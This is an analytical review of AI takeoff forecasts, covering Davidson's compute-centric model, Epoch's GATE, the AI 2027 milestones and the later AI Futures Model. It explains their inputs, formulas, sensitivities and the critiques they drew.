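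More strangely, the reviewer also found that raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks can make the simulated wake-up come earlier. Suppose a forecaster decides that these tasks need 1,000 times as much compute as previously thought, so that AGI needs 10^39 operations, but leaves the 20 percent mark at 10^32. The wake-up then comes about two and a half years earlier. This happens because the program fills in the curve below 20 percent by stretching the whole curve in proportion to the gap, so lengthening the upper part also lengthens the lower part. The 6 percent mark falls from about 10^30.7 operations to 10^29.7, even though the forecaster learned nothing new about the easiest tasks.

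The reverse happens if some method could turn AI that does 20 percent of tasks into AGI with almost no extra compute. Takeoff shrinks to about nine months, but wake-up comes three years later.

To remove the effect, the reviewer rewrote the program so that requirements below the 20 percent mark no longer depend on the gap. With AGI at 10^39 operations, takeoff then lasts 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson reasonably replied that if tasks lie close together above the 20 percent mark, they probably lie closer together below it too. There is little evidence for either version. The difference of more than two years comes entirely from the shape of the curve below the 20 percent mark, which is outside the interval being measured and which Davidson chose partly for convenience.

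### Do more researchers mean faster research?

A second detailed review, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2023, gave five reasons to expect full automation later than Davidson did. The easiest to test in the model concerned the parallelization penalty. Davidson used an exponent of 0.7, but the reviewer preferred something closer to 0.1, citing Tamay Besiroglu's estimates of 0.02 to 0.13 for machine learning. Ten times as much research effort produces results five times as fast with an exponent of 0.7, but only 1.26 times as fast with 0.1. Lowering the exponent alone moved full automation from 2040 to 2045 on the best-guess settings. A stronger penalty also makes AI's help less valuable, so it should lengthen takeoff.

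One commenter replied that the delay was only two or three years under settings that make AGI easier to develop. The commenter also questioned whether the penalty should apply to AI's help at all. If AI takes over the coding and each researcher works twice as fast, the number of people who have to coordinate stays the same, but the formula still raises the extra output to the power of 0.7, as though the company had hired twice as many people. Another commenter pointed out that copies of an AI can share what they learn far more completely than human colleagues can.

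The reply about coding is convincing early in takeoff, when AI mostly makes existing researchers faster. It is weaker near the end, when a company might run millions of AI researchers at once and have to find separate work for all of them. The reviewer's test also has a weakness, because lowering the exponent reduces the progress that the model attributes to human researchers, whose past record is known. Matching that record with an exponent of 0.1 would require higher returns to research, which would cancel some of the delay.

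The reviewer also argued that training data may get worse, that AI of the time lacked common sense, that automation may add less to economic growth than Davidson assumed, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could interrupt the supply of advanced chips for about 20 months. Some of these would delay AGI but not necessarily lengthen takeoff. For example, an interruption to the chip supply lengthens takeoff only if it happens after AI reaches the 20 percent mark.

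### GATE and the distance still to go

Epoch AI later built a model of AI and the economy, *GATE* (2025). In Davidson's model, investment grows at preset rates before and after wake-up. GATE instead calculates how much an imaginary planner would invest to maximise the value of people's consumption over time, allowing for the cost of building chip factories and data centres quickly.

GATE keeps Davidson's gap but uses a simpler curve. The share of tasks that AI can do stays at a starting value until effective compute reaches a threshold, and then rises in a straight line with each OOM:

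share automated = starting share + (1 − starting share) × (OOMs past the threshold ÷ gap)

Taken literally, this changes what the gap measures. If the starting share is close to zero, AI reaches 20 percent a fifth of the way across the gap, so a gap of four OOMs leaves only 3.2 OOMs between 20 and 100 percent. According to a footnote, users can also treat the threshold itself as the point where AI can do 10 or 20 percent of tasks, so anyone comparing the two models has to check which reading applies.

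*GATE* lets users try a wide range of gaps, and not all of them make sense with every requirement for AGI. Leading models in late 2024 had used the equivalent of roughly 10^27 operations. If AGI needs 10^30, a gap of four OOMs would mean that AI had passed the 20 percent mark well before then. One way to avoid such contradictions is to express the gap as a fraction of the distance still to go:

gap fraction = (C(100%) − C(20%)) ÷ (C(100%) − C(initial))

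Here C is effective compute in OOMs, and C(initial) is the largest training run when the forecast begins. Davidson's four-OOM gap was about 0.35 of the distance from the largest run of 2022 to AGI. If the gap were 0.52 of the distance, the 20 percent mark would fall just before the halfway point. With an initial run of 10^27 operations, the gap would be 4.7 OOMs if AGI needs 10^36 operations and 1.6 OOMs if it needs 10^30.

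Using a gap fraction below one ensures that the 20 percent mark never lies in the past, but it also makes the length of takeoff depend directly on the requirement for AGI. With a fraction of 0.52, overestimating that requirement 100-fold makes the gap about one OOM too wide.

### How the inputs have fared

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander compared several of these inputs with actual outcomes, using data from Epoch and John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model. Cotra's and Davidson's estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, so they had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. Physical compute still grew somewhat faster than they assumed, partly because companies trained their models for longer.

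The forecasts were most wrong about algorithms, which became about three times as efficient each year instead of the predicted 30 percent more efficient. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold, or about 1.0 OOM a year instead of 0.6. At a constant rate, four OOMs would take just under four years instead of just over seven, before counting any help from AI. Crox's own reading of the original website settings gave a lower prediction for effective compute growth, about 2.5-fold a year.

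Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one image-recognition study, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known system from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers can't directly optimize a system that nobody has built. Later research showed that the apparent pace can vary tenfold between tasks, and is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found. Cotra had said that this input received the least thought. The measured total of about one OOM a year is also roughly what Davidson's slides gave for the decade before 2023, so the simulation was wrong largely because it projected that growth would slow.

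Alexander reports that the model gives 2030 for AGI when Crox reruns it with Epoch's numbers. That date depends on Crox's judgment as well as on measured inputs. Crox judged that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. Working up from there, Crox cut the requirement for AGI 5,000-fold, from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. Faster growth in compute and algorithms alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034, while the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028. Crox's scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035, with an average of about 2030.

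Crox's central scenario also shortens the interval. In it, AI can automate 20 percent of AI research tasks by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all by the end of 2028. Going from 20 percent to all of them takes about two years, less than half of Davidson's median of 4.3 years for the same tasks. Researchers can measure growth in compute and algorithms, but they cannot yet check the 2.5 percent figure in the same way. Crox's conservative scenario assumes 1 percent, a wider gap and slower growth. In that scenario, AI takes until the early 2030s to speed up AI research significantly.

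## April 2025: From superhuman coder to superintelligent AI researcher

Davidson's 20 and 100 percent marks describe what AI could do across a whole economy. In the forecast behind AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland look instead at the jobs inside one AI company, which the scenario calls OpenBrain. They measure takeoff from when AI can do the work of the company's best coder, and forecast when it will reach three more milestones: doing the work of the company's best researcher, being far better than any person at research, and being far better than any person at every cognitive task.

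The change of subject reflects a different view of what drives takeoff. In Davidson's model, much of the progress comes from extra spending and better chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland hold training compute fixed, so all progress comes from software, meaning better algorithms and data. They focus on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas better chips take a long time to manufacture in large numbers. Their forecast is conditional on the superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, as in the scenario, and estimates how long it would then take to reach a superintelligent AI researcher.

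### The four milestones

A *superhuman coder* (SC) matches the best human coder at the programming side of AI research, works faster, and is cheap enough for an AI company to run many copies. Under the full definition, the company must be able to use 5 percent of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers. The agents must, on average, finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder, not counting time spent waiting for experiments to run. A company with 1,000 researchers would therefore need 30,000 agents that on average do in one hour what takes its best coder 30 hours. The agents must also cover the specialities of the company's other top coders.

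Coding here means building, running and monitoring experiments. Choosing experiments and learning from their results is a separate skill, called research taste. An SC has some research taste, and Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the first SC's would be about as good as that of the company's 25th-percentile researcher.

A *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) can do the best researcher's whole job, including the parts that need research taste, and meets the same standards of number and speed. Once one exists, AI research no longer needs people. In the scenario, OpenBrain has computing power equal to about 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2027. Five percent of that could run 200,000 copies of the AI, which would get as much done as 50,000 of the best researchers working at 30 times human speed.

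A *superintelligent AI researcher* (SIAR) is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher at the company. It must also meet the same standards of number and speed. The forecast measures the gap on a log scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. If the best researcher is 4 times as good as the median, twice the gap is a factor of 4 × 4 = 16, so the SIAR is 16 times as good as the best researcher and 64 times as good as the median. These ratios describe the value of a researcher's work. The company's overall progress grows by less because its supply of chips for experiments is limited.

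*Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) meets the same test in every cognitive task, but is compared with the whole profession instead of one company's staff. If the best tax lawyer in the world is three times as good as the median one, ASI has to be nine times as good as the best.

### From human-only time to calendar time

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same method for each step from one milestone to the next. They first estimate the human-only time, which is how long the step would take if the company reached the first milestone but couldn't use its new AI for research. The same people would keep working with the same chips, and they couldn't do a training run larger than the one that produced the superhuman coder. The forecasters then estimate the AI R&D progress multiplier at the start and end of the step. They assume that it grows by the same ratio for each equal share of the work, and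 run a simulation many times with different human-only times.

| Step | Human-only years, median (80% range) | Multiplier at start and end | Calendar years, median (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 (1.5 to 10), but a 15% chance of 0 | 5 and 25 | 0.3 (0 to 0.95) |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 and 250 | 0.3 (0.04 to about 6) |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 and 2,000 | 0.16 (0.01 to over 100) |

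Take the first step. Four years of human work would take 0.8 years at a constant 5 times the speed and 0.16 years at 25 times. Since the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 along the way, the answer lies in between. When the multiplier grows by a steady ratio, the formula is:

calendar time = human-only time × (1/*m*₁ − 1/*m*₂) ÷ ln(*m*₂/*m*₁)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the multipliers at the start and the end, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives 0.4 years for the first step, and the 15 percent chance that there is no gap lowers the median to about 0.3. For the other two steps, the formula gives 0.3 and 0.16 years, the same as the simulated medians. The central forecast therefore follows almost entirely from three estimates of human-only time and four multipliers.

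The three steps add up to 118 years of human work. The last step accounts for 95 of those years but takes only about two months, because by then AI speeds up research at least 250-fold. The first step requires only four years of human work but takes about four months. Errors in the early multipliers therefore affect the total time much more than equally large errors in the later ones.

Counting from March 2027, the median dates are July 2027 for the SAR, November 2027 for the SIAR and April 2028 for ASI, a little over a year in total. This median total is longer than the sum of the three steps' medians because each step has a small chance of taking very long. The 80 percent range for ASI runs from June 2027, three months after the starting date, to some time after 2100. The scenario reaches ASI in December 2027, four months before the median, because its writers settled its dates before they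 had finished adjusting the forecast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's published range for the step from SAR to SIAR has an upper end of 56 years, which is probably a misprint for 5.6. If AI always speeds up the work at least 25-fold, 380 years of human work can't take more than about 15 years. Their own dates imply six or seven years, and the formula gives six.

The simulation varies the human-only times but keeps the multipliers fixed, so the true uncertainty is wider than these ranges. If all four multipliers were half as large, every step would take twice as long. Kokotajlo and Lifland list the fixed multipliers among the forecast's limitations. They also note that the forecast leaves out growth in compute, which would shorten the interval.

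### How long people would need

For the first step, Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the possibilities into four cases:

| What separates the SC from an SAR | Probability | Human-only years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or very little | 15% | 0 |
| Training on new skills, at no greater cost in compute | 25% | 2 (1 to 4) |
| Training on new skills that needs much more compute | 30% | 5 (2 to 15) |
| An unsolved scientific problem | 30% | 5 (2 to 15) |

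In the first case, coding might turn out to be the last missing skill, because people are bad at predicting which skills will be hard to automate. In the third, AI might have to practise running large research projects that last for years of its own working time, which would be too expensive until algorithms improved. The fourth covers problems such as learning from very little data, or training AI on work that is hard to check. An automatic test can show that code runs, but not that a piece of research matters. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect such problems to take years but not decades, because game-playing AI overcame many similar ones between AlphaGo and EfficientZero, a later system that learns from far less data. They acknowledge that all of these figures are judgements.

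The forecast calculates the 19 years for the second step. It assumes that people will have done about 10 years' worth of research, measured at the 2025 pace, by the time AI matches the company's median researcher, and that another 5 years' worth of human research then produces an SAR, which matches the best researcher. Total research therefore grows from 10 to 15 years, a factor of 1.5, as AI goes from matching the median researcher to matching the best.

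The forecast also assumes that each doubling of total research improves AI's research ability by the same factor. Crossing a gap twice as wide on the log scale therefore requires total research to grow by 1.5 twice over:

15 × (15/10)² − 15 ≈ 19 years

The result is very sensitive to the 5 years. If getting from the median researcher to an SAR takes 10 years of human work instead, total research doubles from 10 to 20 years, and the next step needs it to double twice more:

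20 × (20/10)² − 20 = 60 years

Doubling the work for one step therefore triples the work for the next. With the same multipliers, the median calendar time from SAR to SIAR would rise from about four months to almost a year. The range for the second step is so wide because Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the original 5-year estimate an 80 percent range of 1 to 25 years.

For the third step, Kokotajlo and Lifland treat the gap between the SIAR and ASI as about one and a half times the gap between the SAR and the SIAR. They guess that becoming equally superhuman by the standards of the whole field takes a bit less than one SAR-to-SIAR jump, and that extending this from AI research to all other cognitive work takes about half a jump more. They then add a little for diminishing returns. Putting the central values into the same kind of formula gives about 80 years, and the simulated median is 95. The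 upper end reaches a million years because errors in the earlier steps compound. They think this figure is probably too high, though they can imagine software progress almost stopping if nobody ever adds more compute.

### Does progress speed up or slow down?

Each discovery makes the next one harder, but it also makes the AI researchers better. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the balance between these effects with *r*, the number of times AI's research ability doubles when total research doubles. In the five-year case, AI's ability grows about fivefold while total research grows by half, so *r* is about 4. In the ten-year case, it is about 2.3.

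If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates even without new chips. For AI to become twice as good at research, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The AI then does the next round of research twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long as the one before. This ratio is 0.59 if *r* is 4, 0.71 if *r* is 2, and 1 if *r* is 1. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast from the group behind AI 2027, the ratio in the April 2025 forecast was about 0.7, and that forecast's estimate of *r* was crude.

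Davidson's best guess for *r* was 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. At 1.2, each doubling would take 0.89 times as long as the last. Davidson mainly measured how much less compute newer algorithms need to match an old system, then doubled the result to allow for new abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this adjustment is too small. They would rather measure how much more compute old algorithms would need to match a *new* system, which could be an enormous amount. For comparison, they say the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without ever playing as well as the best chess programs. The point is reasonable, but they also say this kind of progress is harder to measure, so their argument doesn't yield a particular value of *r*.

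Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that *r* is probably near or below 1 once the calculation includes experiments and data. In that case, any software explosion would end before AI software became 10 times as efficient. By default, Epoch's GATE model limits all future software gains to a factor of 10,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider that far too low, and the default limit in Davidson's model is a trillion.

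### Where the multipliers come from

The estimate for the SC starts from a guess that coding becomes about 100 times as fast. Research as a whole speeds up much less, because people still have to choose the experiments and chips still have to run them. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore guess how much more a company could get out of the same chips if coding took almost no time:

| Effect of fast, cheap coding | Factor |
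|---|---|
| Giving most of the chips to the most important project at any moment | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 |
| Learning more from each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that all the copies share | 0.8 to 1 |

Multiplied together, these give 5.8, which they round down to 5.

A similar list for the SAR gave a multiplier of 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland discarded this because it felt too high, and used two other methods that gave 26 and 24.

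The first of these methods assumes that everyone at the company works 30 times as fast, which leaves a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of their work. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that they would work at 60 percent of their usual speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent, since leading companies' research depends more on compute, and extrapolated to 22 percent for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22 percent is about 7. (Their formula gives 26 percent and almost 8, but the error makes little difference.) They multiplied the 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best. Finally, they roughly halved the result because copies of one AI lack the variety of a human team.

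The factor of 2.5 comes from a survey of eight people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the forecasters asked friends who were working or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two hypothetical versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as its best researcher and one where everyone was as good as its median researcher. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first version, while the forecasters had guessed 4. A real company already has some excellent researchers, so they counted only half of this gain on the log scale, taking the square root of 6.25 to get 2.5.

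The other method starts from five interviews described in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, current and former researchers at leading AI companies imagined each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast. In this scenario, compute for experiments kept growing as usual, and the company had additional compute to run the copies. Estimates of how much faster progress would be varied widely. One researcher thought that three years of progress would take two years, and another that 60 years of progress would take three. A third expected the next three years of progress to go 10 times as fast, but the next ten years of progress only about three times as fast.

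The average of the five, on a log scale, was about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled it, because about half of AI progress comes from compute, which the copies would not speed up. They then multiplied by 2.5 to adjust from copies of ordinary employees to copies of the best one, which gave 24.

The estimates of 24 and 26 don't confirm each other as strongly as they seem to, because both include the factor of 2.5 from the same eight friends. The interviews are also a small sample, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. But they help explain what went wrong with the estimate of 417. When the interviewees separately estimated the gains from fewer bugs, better experiments and other improvements, the gains multiplied to an average of 14, almost three times their direct estimates of the total. People seem to overestimate the total when they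 multiply many separate improvements, perhaps because some of the gains overlap.

That also casts doubt on the SC's multiplier of 5, which comes from the same kind of list. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge the problem, but point out that they also left out any help an SC would give in choosing experiments, which would raise the multiplier. If the multiplier were 2.5, four years of human work on the first step would take about 0.6 years instead of 0.4.

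The multiplier for the SIAR also depends on the survey of eight. When asked about research taste alone, the respondents said a company of the best researchers would progress 3.25 times as fast as a company of median ones. The SIAR is two such gaps above the SAR, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. Using the full figure of 6.25 would have given almost 1,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the lower figure because taste is likely to limit progress once coding takes little effort. For ASI, they roughly estimated a further factor of 8, which gives 2,000.

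### The slower forecast from FutureSearch

Kokotajlo and Lifland also published forecasts by professional forecasters at the research company FutureSearch, who expected a slower takeoff:

| Step | Kokotajlo and Lifland, median | FutureSearch, median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 0.3 years | 0.55 years (0 to 2.1) |
| SAR to SIAR | 0.3 years | 1 year (0.1 to 2.1) |

Four forecasters contributed to the first row and three to the second. The second row assumes that the SAR arrives in 2027. For that step, the FutureSearch group gave a median human-only time of 11.5 years, less than the 19 years in the main forecast, but expected it to take about three times as long on the calendar. Dividing the median human-only time by the median calendar time suggests that they expected AI to speed up this research about 12-fold, compared with about 60-fold in the main forecast, so the groups disagreed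 mostly about how much AI would help.

*Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (FutureSearch, 2025) explains that experiments can take weeks or months and that researchers have to wait for the results before deciding what to do next. FutureSearch's forecasters also think AI would need a lot of background knowledge about the company and its staff to make good decisions. They doubt that many AI companies would devote most of their resources to AI for internal use, since OpenAI was talking more about consumer revenue than about transformative AI.

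### Bottlenecks

In April 2025, Steve Newman published the most detailed version of the bottleneck argument, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a process that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If 1 percent of AI research still has to happen at human speed, the whole can go at most 100 times as fast. For a multiplier of 2,000, that share can be at most 0.05 percent. Newman pointed out that AI research includes many tasks besides experiments, such as cleaning data, designing tests and managing training runs, and that some of these will probably be hard for AI.

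Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated this objection and argued that AI can make up for a slow activity by doing another one better. If AI chooses experiments that are 10 times as valuable, research goes 10 times as fast even if each experiment takes as long as before. Newman answered that this works for some activities but not for all.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a stronger reply in the comments. By definition, an SAR can do the best researcher's whole job 30 times as fast, so it can't be hopeless at any important part of that job. Even if AI is no better than people at the hardest 1 percent of the work and extra copies don't help, it still does that work 30 times as fast, which raises the limit from 100 to 3,000. Newman accepted that his objection had depended mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones.

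The reply leaves open how long it would take to build such an AI. If a few parts of research are very hard to automate, the SAR arrives later, and the estimate of 4 years of human-only time is too short. Newman agreed that this, together with a doubt about the SC's multiplier of 5, was closer to the real objection. In *When Decades Become Days*, a later essay on the blog Second Thoughts, Newman argues that automating 80 percent of an engineer's work would not make AI research five times as fast, because progress also depends on chips and data. To reach that speed, AI would have to take over much more than 80 percent of all the work in AI research or choose experiments better than the experts do.

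A shortage of chips for experiments is harder to dismiss, since it would remain however skilled we assume the AI to be. Most of the researchers in the Forethought interviews said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run, and one said their company already had a backlog. They disagreed about whether better planning could get around this. One thought good researchers already choose experiments about as well as the noisy results allow. Others thought AI could learn much more from the same chips by reading the entire research literature or finding ways to test ideas at a small scale. Small tests have limits, though, because some methods work only in large models.

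Greenblatt thought that taste and flawless execution might make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful, but also considered the forecast's multipliers too high and its human-only times somewhat too long. These errors would partly cancel, and on balance Greenblatt expected a somewhat slower takeoff than forecast, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

Newman also argued that complex projects usually take longer than planned, which Kokotajlo accepted as a reasonable criticism. One of the forecasters replied that such pessimism would have made their earlier predictions worse, because their median date for AGI had moved from about 2060 to about 2031 in three years. Greenblatt added that unexpected difficulties slow both people and AI, so they affect the human-only times but not the multipliers.

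### Extrapolating beyond the best researcher

The last two milestones depend on the assumption that AI can surpass the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that differences in research taste show no sign of levelling off among the best researchers, and that it would be a coincidence if the best person alive were right at the limit. They suggest that a population a thousand or a million times as large would probably include someone with about 10 times the taste of today's best, roughly the level of the SIAR. AI designers also have many more options than evolution had with the human brain.

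These arguments make it plausible that AI could go well beyond the human range, but they don't establish how far. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the ocean until it gets too deep and then wonders how deep it is miles from shore. The limit may also differ between skills. *When Decades Become Days* mentions the view that even a superintelligence might not be much better than the best people at forecasting or persuasion. ASI, which is defined as being far better at *every* cognitive task, would then be impossible even if AI had surpassed people at almost everything that matters.

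The step from AI research to all other work has the least support. A commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* found it "under-argued" given its importance. Someone replied that managing long research projects teaches general skills, and that AI able to learn from little data could quickly pick up the rest, but conceded that the forecasters had never got around to justifying this step properly.

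Newman's second essay gives a reason for doubt, which is that some knowledge comes only from using a system in the world. Waymo's engineers, for example, evidently did not foresee that the company's idle self-driving cars would honk at each other in the middle of the night when parked next to two apartment buildings in San Francisco. In AI 2027, AI becomes superhuman at biology and business within months, which leaves little time for biologists to contribute or for the AI to run a business. Even a one-year delay for real-world testing would roughly double the median takeoff time, but it would not change the date of the SIAR.

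Lifland discussed the method again in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Lifland considers the human-only times the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard even to know how to ask an expert about them. Kokotajlo supplied some of the original figures from intuition, and Lifland extrapolated from those to the later milestones.

Lifland still defends multiplying the pace of human research by the AI multiplier, because the forecast compares people and AI at the same stage of research, when both face equally hard problems. By contrast, the separate forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive assumed that a multiplier of 2 would keep doubling the pace of progress, without accounting for later discoveries being harder.

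In the same interview, Lifland explained that the sooner AI can do all coding, the less time it will probably take to get from there to superintelligence. If full coding automation comes soon, it must have taken relatively little compute and few new algorithms, and the remaining steps will probably be easier too. The one-year median therefore applies to an SC that arrives in March 2027, and a later arrival would suggest a longer takeoff. By the time of the interview, Lifland's own median had lengthened to about two years, counted from a somewhat weaker kind of AI coder.

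## December 2025 to August 2026: Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner replaced the AI 2027 forecasts with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. It simulates a leading company's chips, staff and software from the present onward, and each run produces its own milestone dates. This removes the need to guess how long people would take to get from one milestone to the next without AI help. The forecasters also changed the milestones, so their new takeoff times cover a slightly different stretch of progress from the one-year median in AI 2027.

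### What a company would rather give up

The new starting point is the *Automated Coder* (AC), AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AC has arrived when the company could get at least as much coding done with AI and no engineers as with engineers and no AI, using no more than 5 percent of its computing power to run the AI.

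A company could pass this test and still badly need its engineers. Suppose a project takes them 100 hours without AI. The AI can do 95 percent of the work almost instantly, but takes 20 times as long as people on the remaining 5 percent. Working alone, it also needs 100 hours, so it just qualifies as an AC. Together they need 5 hours, because people do the part the AI is bad at. Losing either the engineers or the AI would make the project take 20 times as long. The forecasters often describe the AC as "full automation of coding", which suggests something stronger than the test requires.

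An Automated Coder (AC) only has to replace the company's existing coding staff, while AI 2027's superhuman coder (SC) needs a 30-fold advantage in speed and numbers. For the same course of events, takeoff therefore starts earlier and lasts longer when measured from the AC than from the SC.

The forecasters also made the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) easier to reach. It must still do everything an AC does and have research taste as good as the company would have if all its researchers were as skilled as its best one, but it no longer needs the 30-fold advantage. The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) must still exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median, now measured in standard deviations. In Lifland's original settings, the best researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and chooses experiments worth 3.7 times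 as much as the median researcher's. An SIAR would be 9.3 standard deviations above the median. If the value of experiments keeps growing by the same factor with each standard deviation, an SIAR's experiments would be worth about 51 times as much as the median researcher's and 14 times as much as the best researcher's. A survey of 12 people gave some support for a steady rate within the human range, but nobody has evidence about what happens nine standard deviations above the median.

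*Top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI) is a new milestone between the SAR and artificial superintelligence (ASI). In nearly every kind of cognitive work, a TED-AI matches or beats the leading human specialists. For the simulation, AI Futures Project uses a more concrete test, which an AI meets if a large technology company that had it today could, with three months to prepare, fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States. The company need not automate them all at the same time, but half of the country's AI computing power must be enough to automate any tenth of them. This test may be easier to meet than the general definition, because AI could replace the people in most jobs without being as good as the best of them.

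ASI has to do the same 95 percent of jobs, while exceeding the best person by twice the gap between the best person and the median professional. Some professions are far more selective than others, so the forecasters define the median professional as the median of everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, if they had all trained for the job.

The simulation tracks AI research in some detail but not law, medicine or engineering. To estimate when TED-AI arrives, the forecasters guess how far an AI's research ability must exceed an SAR's before the AI also dominates top experts in other fields. They call this conversion very rough. The end of the interval from AC to TED-AI therefore depends on a guess about how well research skill carries over to other work.

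### Coding, taste and self-improvement

At the centre of the model is a formula for how fast AI software improves:

growth rate of software efficiency = research taste × experiment throughput ÷ (software efficiency)^β

Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and on chips for running experiments. The exponent β makes each gain harder than the last. More efficient software raises effective compute. This improves AI's coding and research taste, which speeds up the next round of research.

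The time until the Automated Coder arrives depends on growth in compute and the human workforce, and on the help that AI already gives. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more coding tasks. In the model, however, 100 times as much coding labour is worth only about as much as the original coders working 10 times as fast.

**Automating research taste.** Between the AC and the SAR, the pace depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste is when the AC arrives, and how quickly taste improves after that. The forecasters are very unsure about the effect of coding, with a 90 percent range of 2-fold to 201-fold for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research. Taste improves slowly at first, because the AI replaces only the researchers it is better than, starting with the weakest. Once the AI chooses all the experiments, any improvement in its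 taste applies to all of them.

After the SAR, better coding matters less and less because the company runs short of chips for experiments. Progress comes mainly from better research taste and additional compute. In some runs, AI goes from SAR to ASI within months. In others, progress stops accelerating and the company has to wait for more compute.

### Faster doublings from taste alone

To see whether this last period would speed up by itself, the forecasters imagine that the company gets no more chips and no further help from better coding, so only taste improves. They call the result a taste-only singularity if each doubling of research speed then takes less time than the one before, which means that *b*, the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one, is below 1.

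With the median settings, taste doubles after software efficiency has doubled about four times. By then β, which is 0.315, has made further progress about 2.4 times as hard. Researchers with twice the taste, facing problems 2.4 times as hard, take 1.2 times as long over the next doubling, so *b* is about 1.2. The general formula is:

*b* = 2^(β/*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, which is 0.248 in the median case. Progress accelerates if *m* is greater than β.

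In AI 2027's model, *b* was about 0.7. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 3.2 years with a ratio of 0.7 and 26 years with a ratio of 1.2. Most of the change comes from a new estimate of how quickly taste improves, which the forecasters based on how fast AI passed through the human range on various earlier measures. The estimate is so uncertain that *b* falls below 1 in 38 percent of runs and below 0.7 in 17 percent.

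The full model also includes growing compute, which AI 2027's takeoff forecast left out, so a *b* of 1.2 does not imply that takeoff takes decades. The chance of getting from SC to ASI at least as fast as AI 2027's median is, by coincidence, also 38 percent. Very slow takeoffs also became less likely, because a company that runs out of ideas can still make progress by waiting for more chips.

### From the model to Lifland's forecast

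The December results for the interval from AC to ASI, with Lifland's settings, were:

| Time from AC to ASI | Model | Lifland's final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland's judgement-based adjustments to the model barely change the chance of a very fast takeoff but make a slow one much less likely. The model's median interval was about five years, while Lifland's own median was about two.

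The main reason is that the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip manufacturing and the wider economy. These effects take longer to matter than better software, but Lifland thinks a year might be enough. A company with vast amounts of AI labour could also switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Lifland thinks unknown mistakes in the model are more likely to mean that the real takeoff will be slower than modelled, but the reasons to expect a faster one seemed stronger.

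Kokotajlo also shortened the model's interval, to a median of about 1.5 years, and trusted the model less about takeoff than about dates. It makes sense to adjust for real factors the model omits, but the size of the adjustment is a personal estimate, so the simulation did not produce the two-year median.

### Finding the start with time horizons

The forecasters first used time horizons to estimate when an AC would arrive. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled people need for the coding tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability. An AI with an 80 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds about 80 percent of the time at tasks that take people an hour. The forecasters extended the trend in time horizons to the level they thought an AC would have, and used the result to set the effective compute an AC requires.

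In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80 percent horizon required for an AC from three years to one, after being impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At a steady four months per doubling, the shorter required horizon alone brings the AC forward by about six months.

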